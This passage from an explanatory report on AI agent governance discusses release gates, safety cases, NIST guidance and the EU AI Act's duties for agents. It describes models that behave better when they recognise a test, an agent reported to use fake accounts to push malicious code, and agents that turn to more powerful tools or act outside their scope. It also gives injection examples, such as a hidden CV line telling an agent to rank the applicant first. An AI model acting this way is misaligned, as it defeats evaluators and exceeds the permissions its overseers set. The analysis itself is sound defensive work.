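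A separate question is who can block a release. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign about OpenAI's governance, quotes court testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that it had twice "formally requested a delay of models". So the committee does sometimes intervene, but it is part of the organisation that wants to release the model.

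OpenAI would like the evidence for such decisions to take the form of a *safety case*. Its September 2026 document, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, describes this as a comprehensive, structured, evidence-based argument about risk, like those used in other safety-critical industries. The document argues that some structured documentation should be required for any frontier reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) run to continue. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration because AI shows new and unexpected behaviour at each level of capability, which makes its safety harder to argue for than that of an aircraft or a nuclear plant.

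A safety case for the report assistant would be much smaller. The claim might be that the assistant can't send records to anyone except Maria. The argument would be that only one credential can send email, and that a policy check fixes the recipient of every email sent with it. The inventory, the direct attempts and the adversarial tests would supply the evidence. Writing the argument out exposes its assumptions, such as that no other tool can send data. If somebody later adds a calendar tool that emails invitations, anyone reading the case can see that this assumption no longer holds, whereas an earlier test score of 97% wouldn't reveal the problem.

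Anthropic has published more numbers for a single safeguard. Claude Code's automatic reviewer missed about nine of the 52 real cases of overreach in the company's test. Because the sample is small, the true miss rate could be anywhere from roughly 8% to 30%, but an employer can at least plan around that range. Searches after the fact miss cases too, as Anthropic's first search of its transcripts showed.

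METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that developers' policies share several features, including conditions for halting development, a schedule for evaluations, and internal and external oversight. Under these policies, developers also aim to bring out a model's full capabilities in tests, so as not to underestimate them. This aim conflicts with containment, since it led AISI to leave internet access open.

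An employer can't approve an agent on the basis of the model developer's review, because the developer hasn't seen the agent's tools and permissions. A good review is a reason to start the pipeline with that model.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would in real use, in which case a clean test record is little evidence of how it will behave after release. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether improved training or awareness of the evaluation explains why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in follow-up tests. Test scores would be the same under either explanation, but behaviour after release would be quite different.

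Nobody seems to have a reliable way to separate them yet. Apollo Research has asked NIST to help speed up the science of testing for misaligned behaviour, including methods that deal with agents' awareness that they are being evaluated.

The objection is strongest against tests of how a model behaves and barely applies to tests of what the agent is able to do. A mail service that rejects every recipient except Maria will do so whatever the model infers about its situation. This is another reason to put the permission inventory first and to judge adversarial tests by their effects.

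More realistic tests help with the choices that permissions can't settle. One option is to replay records of ordinary programming, which look less like an exam than a purpose-written puzzle does. Another is the limited release, where the tasks are real. If the assistant had no violations in 3,000 contained runs and then has five in its first 300 real tasks, chance is a very poor explanation. Either the model recognised the tests or the tests didn't resemble the work. In both cases, the assistant should go back to an earlier stage. A model that behaves well as long as it detects signs of close supervision could still pass the limited release, so monitoring has to continue afterwards.

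### The cost of strict gates

Critics also object that all this takes time, and the largest gates do take time. OpenAI stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August 2026 and put its largest planned training run on hold. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources to safety work. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October. AISI's riskiest evaluations were also on hold for weeks, during which it learned less about the models it studies.

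These burdens came from repairing containment after it failed, which is partly a reason to build the gates earlier. They are also a poor guide to what an ordinary employer would face. If a run of the report assistant takes four minutes and the company can do 20 at once, 3,000 runs take ten hours. The company can repeat the inventory, the contained tests and any stored attacks overnight whenever the model or a tool changes.

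Fresh attacks, the review of queued emails and the limited release are the slowest stages because they need people. A company could reasonably shorten these stages for an agent that only reads public pages and drafts text. For an agent with more access, the company would do better to narrow the permissions first, which often takes an afternoon and leaves less to test.

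## What NIST frameworks cover

An employer that has narrowed and tested its agent's access may still want to know whether it has met an official standard. In the United States, that standard is usually NIST guidance.

The executive order of September 2026 replaced "AI" with "SI" in official American usage. NIST is updating its communications to match, but documents it published before the order keep the old term. The AI Risk Management Framework of 2023 and a November 2026 report on "SI incidents" therefore concern the same technology, and the new term doesn't imply that a system surpasses people. In NIST's catalogue of security controls, however, SI was already the code for system and information integrity, so control SI-4 is about monitoring any computer system.

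### The AI Risk Management Framework

NIST published the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* in January 2023 as voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI of any kind. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with varying levels of autonomy and produces outputs, such as decisions, that can influence real or virtual environments. This definition is broad enough to include agents.

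NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides AI risk management into four functions. *Govern* covers policies and responsibilities across the organisation, *Map* covers what a system is for and what could go wrong, *Measure* covers testing and monitoring, and *Manage* covers responding to the identified risks and preparing for incidents. The functions contain 72 subcategories, each describing an outcome to reach. NIST says that the subcategories are not a checklist and that organisations may select the ones they need.

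An employer could take the report assistant through the four functions like this:

| Function | Some of the outcomes NIST asks for | What the employer does | What the employer still has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | An inventory of AI systems and defined roles for human oversight | Lists the assistant, names its owner and chooses who approves emails | How much access the owner may give it |
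| Map | A documented scope of use, and documented controls on components, including third-party ones | Records that the assistant sends reports on approved records to one recipient, and that it may use a hosted service | Whether its credentials have to match that scope |
| Measure | Documented security evaluations, tests in realistic conditions and monitoring in production | Runs the tests described in the previous section | Which attacks to try, how many runs to do and what failure rate to accept |
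| Manage | A decision on whether to go ahead, and a way to deactivate the system | Approves the release and gives staff a stop button | How fast the button must work, and whether it also stops the reviewing agent |

None of the 72 subcategories mentions permissions, credentials or privileges. Suppose one company gives the assistant all 11 permissions from the earlier example and another gives it only two. Both could honestly complete every row of the table. The first company would have to document the possible loss of all three folders and show that the remaining risk is within its tolerance. But it sets that tolerance itself, and NIST lists accepting a risk as one possible response.

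The documentation still has some value. Under the Govern function, executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk, and an executive who reads that a report-writing tool can delete every folder may well ask why it has that permission.

NIST intended the framework to apply across sectors and uses, so the same outcomes have to make sense for a loan model and a medical scanner. A rule about email recipients would be out of place, and it would be unfair to judge the framework as a failed security standard for lacking one. NIST leaves the detail to a companion playbook of suggested actions and to *profiles*, which adapt the framework to particular technologies or industries.

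NIST has not yet published a profile for agents. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* page lists a generative AI profile from July 2024, with no later edition, and an April 2026 concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure. NIST is revising the framework, but version 1.0 is still current. The only specific changes NIST mentions are the White House's July 2025 requests to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. These changes would not affect an agent's permissions.

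### Least privilege in SP 800-53

SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, is much more specific. Federal agencies must use it for their own systems, and other organisations adopt it by choice or under contract. Its least-privilege control, AC-6, requires an organisation to give users, and processes acting for them, only the access they need for their assigned tasks. The report assistant is such a process, so AC-6 already covers it.

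AC-6 is also part of the catalogue's *moderate baseline*, the standard set of controls for systems where a breach could do serious harm. In a January 2026 outline on applying the catalogue to AI, NIST (2026) lists AC-6 alongside controls for enforcing access decisions, logging events, isolating processes, tagging personal data and preventing data from leaving a network. Much of what the earlier sections described, including policy checks and data labels, therefore has some basis in the catalogue. NIST argues that the controls can manage risk to AI systems with methods "similar to those required for any type of software".

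American guidance does have a least-privilege rule that applies to agents, but how to apply it is unclear because "assigned tasks" can mean two things.

Suppose the assistant prepares reports from each of the three folders over a year, always processing the records locally. If its assigned task is its whole job, it needs four permissions: one to read each folder and one to send reports. If its task is only the current report, it needs two. Either reading removes at least seven of the original 11 permissions, including every permission to delete, so AC-6 is useful even when an employer reads it loosely. But if the task is the whole job, an injected line in one folder could lead the assistant to send out records from another. The sending permission would also have to cover everyone who receives any report that year.

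The same ambiguity exists for a human clerk, who keeps access to all three folders without anyone calling it a gap in AC-6. Changing a clerk's access for every report would be too burdensome, but software can do it for an agent in moments. Guidance written with clerks in mind could easily omit a protection that takes little effort to apply to agents.

NIST's catalogue seems to require least privilege without explaining how to apply it to an agent. Booth and colleagues, writing for NIST, asked the public how to do this, which they would hardly have needed to do if the catalogue already explained it. In the meantime, organisations can use methods like those of Progent or MiniScope, but two auditors could still disagree about whether the same agent complies.

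### The overlays for agents

NIST plans to supply the missing instructions in *control overlays*. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines these as fully specified sets of controls and supplementary guidance that NIST produces by tailoring a baseline. Of the proposed overlays, one is for single agents and another is for systems of several agents. ExecutiveGov's example is an office copilot that creates calendar entries and streamlines workflows, which is similar to the report assistant.

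Neither agent overlay appears to have come out in draft by early December 2026. On 20 October, NIST changed the name on the project page from COSAiS to COSIS, after the order on wording. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed both agent overlays as "proposed use cases" and offered only one overlay outline, the January one for predictive AI.

The project has slipped several times:

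- After publishing its concept paper in August 2025, NIST aimed to release a first public draft in early fiscal 2026, which began that October.
- In January 2026 it published an annotated outline instead and moved the first draft to between April and June. The agent volume was last in the planned order of release, and NIST expected to finish the whole series in 2027 if it had the resources.
- In May, NIST manager Victoria Pillitteri gave a faster schedule for agents, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026). The predictive draft was due in the summer and the agent guidance in late summer or early autumn.

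The January outline gives some idea of what an agent overlay might contain. NIST keeps the basic requirement of all 11 example controls, adds explanation to each, and suggests a setting for one. For AC-6, NIST explains that an organisation should authorise the minimum access rights that "users, services, models, and pipelines" need to perform the system's assigned functions. That wording could carry over to agents, but its stated aim is to keep unauthorised people away from the model, while the more pressing problem for the report assistant is what the model can access.

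The outline's two examples are also easier than most agent tasks. One system predicts equipment failures from sensor data and creates work orders, and the other screens job applications. Both do the same thing every day, so somebody can list in advance what access they need.

NIST's method could leave out a more important problem, which is overreach by agents that nobody has attacked. The method starts with a list of known attacks on AI, matches them to controls in the catalogue, and then tailors those controls. This suits prompt injection well, but it is less suited to an agent that turns to a more powerful tool after a temporary error, as many did in experiments by Yang and colleagues. If NIST follows the method strictly, it could produce a thorough overlay that hardly deals with such behaviour. However, NIST has asked reviewers to point out gaps and suggest new controls, so the agent volume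 could still cover it.

An overlay can't replace ordinary security. NIST assumes that the organisation already has the moderate baseline in place, and an overlay sometimes includes an enhancement to a control without repeating the control itself.

### Work on identity, standards and attacks

The concept paper by Booth and colleagues proposed a more practical project. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence would build examples with commercial products in its laboratories, then publish a guide explaining how they work. The project would start with agents inside companies, where the company controls both the agent and the systems it uses, and cover agents from untrusted outside sources later.

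Besides the identity standards described earlier, the paper lists two that are relevant to changing permissions. The System for Cross-domain Identity Management could create, update and revoke agents' identities across several systems. Next Generation Access Control represents users, resources and policies as a graph and can update the policies in response to events, which could suit an agent that needs access to a second folder for ten minutes. Booth and colleagues also asked how to determine the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined, and whether the user may see the result. NIST had no answer to this aggregation problem, which also arose in the department closure example.

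Comments closed on 2 April 2026. The ten identity tenets NIST posted in October are the closest thing to a result so far. NIST doesn't seem to have published the practice guide yet.

The AI Agent Standards Initiative has given employers less to use. NIST launched it in early 2026 through CAISI, which ran the 2025 hijacking tests, to support industry-led standards and open protocols for agents. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) expected it to focus on security controls, identity and permissions, interoperability, and testing. CAISI began with consultations, collecting written comments on agent security until 9 March and planning listening sessions in April on barriers to adoption in finance, health care and education. None of this is binding, though Pillsbury notes that NIST's frameworks often influence what regulators and purchasers expect.

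On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft of SP 2400-102, a taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning systems and ways to mitigate them. The draft focuses on agents and has a new index of attacks on them. NIST classifies attacks by the stage of a system's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The draft is open for comment until 18 December 2026.

The taxonomy could help NIST finish the overlays, though it doesn't specify which permissions an employer should remove. The January outline matches controls to attacks listed in the earlier 2025 edition, and an agent overlay will need an equivalent list of attacks on agents. NIST describes the taxonomy as a common language for future standards and practice guides.

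### The October 2026 practices

Most of NIST's published security advice specific to agents comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a joint document with NSA and CISA. It sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on securing sandboxes during model tests.

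The first practice covers technical controls and includes these recommendations:

- Apply least privilege to the agent's access.
- Restrict its network access, where possible to a strict *allowlist* of approved destinations, and route the traffic through a monitored gateway.
- Use disposable infrastructure where possible, and keep agents from communicating outside intended channels.
- Give the agent instructions that clearly state its task and any restrictions.
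- Build ways to block or terminate its activity quickly.
- Assume that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations.

These closely match the failures in AISI's July tests, including the open internet access and the lack of stated limits. An allowlist of only the sites with the necessary tools would have blocked most routes to strangers' projects, although some sites that host tools also host those projects.

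The practices are less precise for an ordinary office agent. An allowlist that let the report assistant connect only to the company's mail server would stop it from uploading records to an unapproved analysis service, but not from emailing them to the wrong person, because that email also goes through the approved server. The agencies recommend least privilege but, as with AC-6, don't explain how to work out which access is necessary. They refer readers to an existing item in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework rather than presenting the recommendation as a new duty.

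The agencies' main new idea is the *control incident*, an event in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits its operator set on the task or on human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. A *near-miss* is an event that narrowly avoided becoming a control incident. A control incident doesn't have to affect anyone outside the organisation or involve hacking. An agent could cause one by making an unauthorised payment or moving a machine without permission.

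A footnote excludes prompt injection. The agencies treat an action that results from injected text, or from a model that somebody has deliberately backdoored, as instructed. For the report assistant, the same upload could therefore fall into different categories:

| What happened | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident under NIST's older definition? |
|---|---|---|
| After an error, the assistant chose an unapproved service and uploaded the records | Yes, if the action was significant | Probably, since it broke security policy |
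| A line injected into a record told it to upload them | No | Yes |
| It attempted the upload on its own and a policy check blocked it | Probably a near-miss | Possibly, as an imminent threat |

Excluding injection leaves a smaller gap than the amount of research on it suggests. The older definition already covers an injected upload, and the same limits on access and networks would reduce the harm from both injection and an agent's own improvising. There is also good reason to separate the two, because an organisation that finds its agent improvising has a different problem from one under attack.

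Staff may have to respond before they know the cause, because finding it requires searching everything the agent read for an injected instruction. Some cases may not fit either category. If one agent's message leads another to act outside its scope, as may have happened in AISI's tests, it is unclear whether the first agent counts as an "adversarial source". A sensible employer would stop the run before classifying the incident.

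The intended audience limits the document more than the footnote does. The agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, notes the document's particular emphasis on unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. The agencies say only that the practices "may also apply to deployers" of such agents. An employer can adopt the recommendations on access, instructions and stopping a run almost unchanged, but has much less use for the one on preventing an agent from copying its model's weights.

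NIST has acknowledged that responsibilities for AI incidents are unclear. In May 2026 it held a workshop on such incidents with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists areas for future work, including an update to its general incident-response guide, SP 800-61, and clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users. If the report assistant leaks records, its employer will have the log of tool calls, but the developer may hold the only evidence of why the model made them. The employer would benefit from agreeing on access to that evidence in its contract before an incident.

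## What the EU AI Act covers

Most of NIST's guidance is voluntary for private companies, but the EU AI Act is binding law. According to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act applies to any provider that places an AI system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A *deployer* is an organisation, such as an employer, that uses the system in its work.

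The Act does not define "AI agent". In an undated FAQ, *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission says the Act's definitions of a general-purpose AI model and an AI system are "sufficient to cover AI agents". It reasons that an agent typically contains a general-purpose AI model and has an interface, which makes the whole thing an AI system.

The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system is close to NIST's. Both cover systems whose outputs can influence virtual environments, which includes an agent that deletes a file through a tool call. *AI Agents under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that agents satisfy every element of the Act's definition.

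The Act's requirements for agents are much less clear. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary". In April 2026, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that the Act covers agents "mainly" as general-purpose AI systems (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems*). In November, the Act's Advisory Forum was still discussing agents as a possible topic for future work (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

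### Intended purpose

The Act bans a few practices, such as harmful manipulation, and places its heaviest duties on *high-risk* systems. A lighter duty applies to many agents. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to design interactive systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents* notes that this rule doesn't apply to an agent that communicates only with other machines.

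A system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, or the product itself, if that product needs an outside safety assessment. It can also be intended for a use listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers eight areas including employment, education and critical infrastructure.

Both routes depend on the system's *intended purpose*, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The agent's permissions are not part of this test.

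### An applicant-ranking agent and a coding agent

Suppose an employer uses an agent to rank job applicants, and the agent can only read applications and write a shortlist. A cloud company uses another agent to write and deploy code. That agent has write access to production systems, so a mistake could delete customers' databases.

The ranking agent is high-risk because Annex III lists recruitment. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain the general rules. A separate chapter on Annex III describes an almost identical tool, which compares CVs with job descriptions and produces a list such as the "top 5 candidates". The Commission classifies this tool as high-risk even though recruiters can override the ranking.

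The provider can't avoid this by requiring a recruiter to approve each shortlist, because human involvement doesn't change the system's purpose. The Act exempts some listed systems that don't materially influence decisions, such as one that only sorts documents into fixed categories. A system that ranks people doesn't qualify, because ranking involves a judgement about them. The exemption also doesn't cover any system that profiles people, which means evaluating personal aspects such as their likely performance at work.

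Dividing the work between several agents doesn't keep a system out of the high-risk category either. If one agent converts CVs to a standard format, a second scores them and a third arranges interviews, the Commission would assess all three as a single system. The draft specifically mentions agentic systems here to stop providers from using system design to avoid the category.

The coding agent is usually not high-risk, because Annex III doesn't list software development and the list is exhaustive. The closest entry is critical digital infrastructure, which includes cloud services and data centres. To fall within it, an AI system must meet two conditions:

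- It must be a *safety component*, which in the Commission's reading means that it directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity.
- The organisation using it must be one that a member state has formally identified as critical.

The Commission's example of a high-risk system in this area is one that controls the fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. The category excludes systems that manage trouble tickets or optimise a network, and systems used only for cybersecurity. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, also narrowed the definition of a safety component. Its recitals exclude systems intended solely for functions such as automation, convenience or performance optimisation. So the coding agent would probably stay outside the category even if the cloud company had been identified as critical.

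| | Applicant-ranking agent | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Read applications, write a shortlist | Change or delete production code and data |
| Serious failure | Rejects qualified people because of a disability | Destroys thousands of customers' data |
| Use listed in Annex III | Yes, recruitment | No |
| High-risk | Yes | No, unless the provider intends it for a safety function or another listed use |

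The Act therefore sets many more requirements for the agent with far less authority. This is defensible because the high-risk rules are meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. A rejected applicant may never learn that software was responsible, while a cloud company has strong commercial reasons to protect its customers' databases.

Other European laws cover much of what the AI Act leaves out. Nannini and colleagues list several that can apply to agents, including data protection law, the Cyber Resilience Act for digital products, and the NIS2 Directive, which requires many important companies to manage cybersecurity risks through measures that include access control. A cloud company that gave a coding agent unlimited access could therefore breach NIS2, even though the AI Act's high-risk rules don't cover the agent. But like NIST's catalogue, these laws don't explain how to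 match an agent's access to a task that changes with each request.

### Agents sold for general use

Many agents have no single purpose. The same product might write reports on Monday and rank applicants on Tuesday.

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues that the user of a tool such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot determines its intended purpose, so a user who applies it to a high-risk task may take on a provider's duties. The Commission's draft puts more of the burden on the original provider. If the provider presents an agent as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of its intended purpose. Terms of service that exclude recruitment wouldn't be enough if the product's advertising showed it sorting CVs.

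On this reading, the coding agent could become high-risk if its provider marketed it as an assistant for any office task, because it could feasibly rank applicants. Its ability to delete a database would still be irrelevant to that classification. Providers could respond by blocking high-risk uses, or they could narrow their advertising without changing what the agent can do.

This position isn't settled. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, and EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. It doesn't seem to have done so by early December. Even the final guidelines won't be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

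### What the high-risk duties require

Suppose the ranking agent also books interviews and sends rejection emails. Five articles of the Act matter most for its permissions and tests. The first four set requirements for its provider, and the fifth applies to the employer.

*Article 9*, on risk management, requires the provider to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and to reduce them through design as far as technically feasible. The provider must also test the system before release against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance.

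For some permissions, Article 9 comes close to a least-privilege rule. An agent that can reject applicants without a recruiter's approval creates an obvious risk to those applicants, and the provider can easily remove that permission. Permission to delete the employer's sales records is also excess authority, but Article 9 has little bearing on it because deleting those records wouldn't affect any applicant's rights.

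The provider also chooses the thresholds. If it accepts unauthorised rejections in up to 5% of runs instead of 1%, it needs about 60 clean runs under the 3/*n* rule instead of about 300. According to Nannini and colleagues, the draft standard on risk management requires providers to consider a system's autonomy when they identify risks. That should help them decide what to test, but the Act sets no acceptable failure rate.

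*Article 12* requires the system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. For an agent, the logs should record each tool call in the same detail that testers need. The Act lists minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems, so it leaves the details for a recruitment agent to the logging standards.

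*Article 14* requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. Oversight must match the system's risks and autonomy. An approval step before each rejection email would help meet this duty, as would a stop button that also halts any sub-agents.

Article 14 also requires that overseers can stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. But it sets no minimum rate for catching mistakes, which matters because most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a dangerous command. A provider could reasonably test recruiters by inserting bad shortlists and counting how many they reject. The Act leaves the question of whether such a test is necessary to the standards.

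Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The system must resist outsiders who try to alter its use or output by exploiting its weaknesses. A clear example is a hidden line in a CV that tells the agent to rank the applicant first, so the provider should run adversarial tests with planted instructions.

Nannini and colleagues argue that any standard implementing this article for tool-using systems must address permissions in the system's architecture. In their view, software outside the model, such as a policy check, has to minimise privileges. This fits the evidence on prompt injection well. However, the draft cybersecurity standard is confidential, so they infer this from the Act's requirements, and the final standard could be vaguer.

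Article 26 applies to deployers. An employer that deploys a high-risk agent must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the agent, monitor it, and suspend its use if it presents a risk. The employer must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. It must also tell workers before using the agent in the workplace, and tell applicants that the agent helps make decisions about them.

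Article 26 is probably the weakest on permissions, even though the employer it regulates usually issues the agent's credentials. If the provider's instructions limit the agent to the applications folder, an employer that also gives it payroll access violates those instructions and therefore breaches Article 26. If the instructions don't mention access, Article 26 doesn't clearly require the employer to limit it. A provider can close much of this gap by listing the exact permissions in its instructions and having the agent refuse to start if it has any others.

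### Changes after the assessment

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a *conformity assessment*, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. For recruitment systems, the provider does this itself. The assessment covers the system at that time, but agents often get new tools, models and memories afterwards.

The Act deals with this by requiring a new assessment for any *substantial modification*. Its text on responsibilities along the value chain defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

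These are plausible readings for the ranking agent, though no court has ruled on any of them:

| Change | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| The provider adds a second calendar service, as its assessment planned | No |
| The provider adds an unplanned tool that searches applicants' social media | Probably, because its tests of accuracy and bias no longer cover what the agent does |
| The model's developer replaces the model with a newer version | Depends on whether the assessment planned for it and whether compliance is affected |
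| The employer uses the agent to choose whom to make redundant | Yes, because the purpose has changed |
| The agent remembers which candidates recruiters preferred, and its rankings gradually shift | Unclear |

The last case is the hardest because nobody decided to change anything. The Act allows a system to keep learning after release without a new assessment if the provider determined the changes in advance and documented them. A provider could plan for the agent to learn which interview times recruiters prefer, but would struggle to document in advance every way stored notes might affect a ranking.

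Nannini and colleagues draw a strong conclusion from this problem. They write that high-risk agents with "untraceable behavioral drift" can't currently meet the Act's essential requirements. *Behavioural drift* is a change in how a system behaves while it is in use. The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. A high-risk system must continue to meet the requirements after release, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment.
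2. To know whether a change is substantial, the provider has to compare the agent's present behaviour with the behaviour it assessed.
3. If the drift is untraceable, the provider can't make that comparison.
4. The provider therefore can't show that the agent still complies.

The argument is sound for the agents it describes, but it depends mostly on their drift being "untraceable". An agent whose changes nobody can trace would have trouble meeting even the logging requirement. The conclusion would matter much more if most useful agents drifted in this way, but the argument doesn't establish that they do.

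A provider can trace much of an agent's drift by fixing the model version and tool list, clearing the agent's memory after each vacancy, and running the same test applications every month. Suppose the agent shortlisted 30% of 1,000 invented applications from disabled candidates at the assessment and 24% six months later. If the results are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 2 percentage points, so chance alone would rarely produce a 6-point fall. With 100 applications, the standard error would be about 6 points, and the provider couldn't tell whether the same fall was due to drift or chance.

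Such tests find only the changes they were designed to measure. The agent might keep ranking invented applicants fairly while learning a new behaviour from real emails. The provider may also be unable to keep the same model version if it rents the model from a company that updates or withdraws it. Nannini and colleagues are therefore probably right about an agent with long-lived memory, a changing model and open-ended tools. For recruitment, this is a reason to build a simpler agent, since ranking applications requires none of those features.

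Their practical advice is sound even if one rejects the stronger claim. They recommend that providers begin with an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems, and the people it affects. This is broader than a permission inventory, but the two would mostly overlap.

### Model developers, agent builders and employers

Three companies may be responsible for one agent. For example, an AI developer may supply the model, a software company may use it to build an agent that ranks job applicants, and a retailer may use that agent to hire staff.

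| Company | Role under the Act | What it controls | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Provider of a general-purpose model | The model's training and capabilities | Documentation for companies that build on the model, and risk management if the model poses systemic risk |
| Software company | Provider of the high-risk system | Tools, instructions, policy checks and updates | Articles 9, 12, 14 and 15, and the conformity assessment |
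| Retailer | Deployer | Credentials, data and staff | Article 26 |

If an instruction injected into a CV leads the agent to email other applicants' details to a stranger, the model provider, the software company and the retailer may all have contributed. The model followed the instruction, the software company's policy check allowed the email, and the retailer's credential let the agent email anyone. The software company has most of the duties under the Act, although it may not be able to inspect the model or see the retailer's settings.

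Under Article 25, the retailer also becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one that remains high-risk, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a retailer that used an agent sold only for coding to rank applicants would take on the provider's duties. Few retailers could meet these duties, because they require technical documentation that most don't have.

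Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with suppliers of its tools and components, covering the information and technical access the provider needs. But it exempts suppliers that publicly release tools, other than general-purpose models, under a free and open-source licence. Agents can use many such tools through MCP servers. If one of these tools starts forwarding applicants' data to an outside service, the provider is still responsible but may have no contract with whoever wrote the tool.

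The rules for general-purpose models add some protection that doesn't depend on what an employer uses the agent for. Models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and others that the Commission designates, count as posing *systemic risk*, and their developers must assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission says a model's autonomy and tool use can be decisive when it considers whether to designate the model.

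A voluntary *code of practice* from July 2025 explains how to do this. Its safety chapter lists access to tools and the level of human oversight among the sources of risk for developers to consider. Its possible safeguards include ways to make groups of agents safer, such as identifying models and monitoring incidents.

These rules apply to the model behind the coding agent even though the agent itself isn't high-risk, and the Commission has started to use them. According to Uuk, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026 how many safety incidents had occurred, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed. This is a useful check on developers, but it doesn't limit the permissions that a cloud company gives its coding agent, and a developer can meet the code's commitments without knowing those permissions.

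### Dates and missing standards

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III and a year later for AI in regulated products. The July amendments, which COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* dates as taking effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them:

| Rules | Date they apply |
|---|---|
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
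| High-risk systems listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

Late technical standards were one of the official reasons for the delay. The Act's requirements are general, and *harmonised standards* are supposed to supply the detail. Once the EU has published a standard's reference in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a system that follows the standard meets the corresponding requirements. Providers can use other methods, including ISO/IEC 42001, but without the same presumption.

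The Commission requested the standards in May 2023. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and that only one harmonised standard was available.

That standard, EN 18286, covers quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as requirements and guidance for the management systems of organisations that provide AI. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* lists it as taking legal effect on 14 October 2026. The standard can help a provider organise its documents and responsibilities, but the standards most relevant to an agent's permissions, logs and oversight were still in development.

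It is also uncertain how well those standards will cover agents. Nannini and colleagues expect them to do so to some extent, because the Act's requirements make this hard to avoid. They also cite a report by The Future Society, a policy organisation, which concluded that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". Outsiders can't easily check either prediction, because most of the drafts were confidential when Nannini and colleagues wrote in April.

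In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho objected to that secrecy and asked the Commission to make the process more open. A company building a recruitment agent for December 2027 has to choose the agent's tools, permissions and logs well before then, so it may have to work from the Act's general wording and adjust the agent when the standards arrive.

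## What ISO/IEC 42001 and agent-specific guidance cover

A company that doesn't want to wait for the European standards can already seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, which dates from 2023. The certificate covers the company's *management system*, meaning the policies, roles, records and reviews through which it handles AI. A certified company can still run a badly configured agent, because the certificate doesn't cover the safety of any particular agent.

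### What an auditor checks

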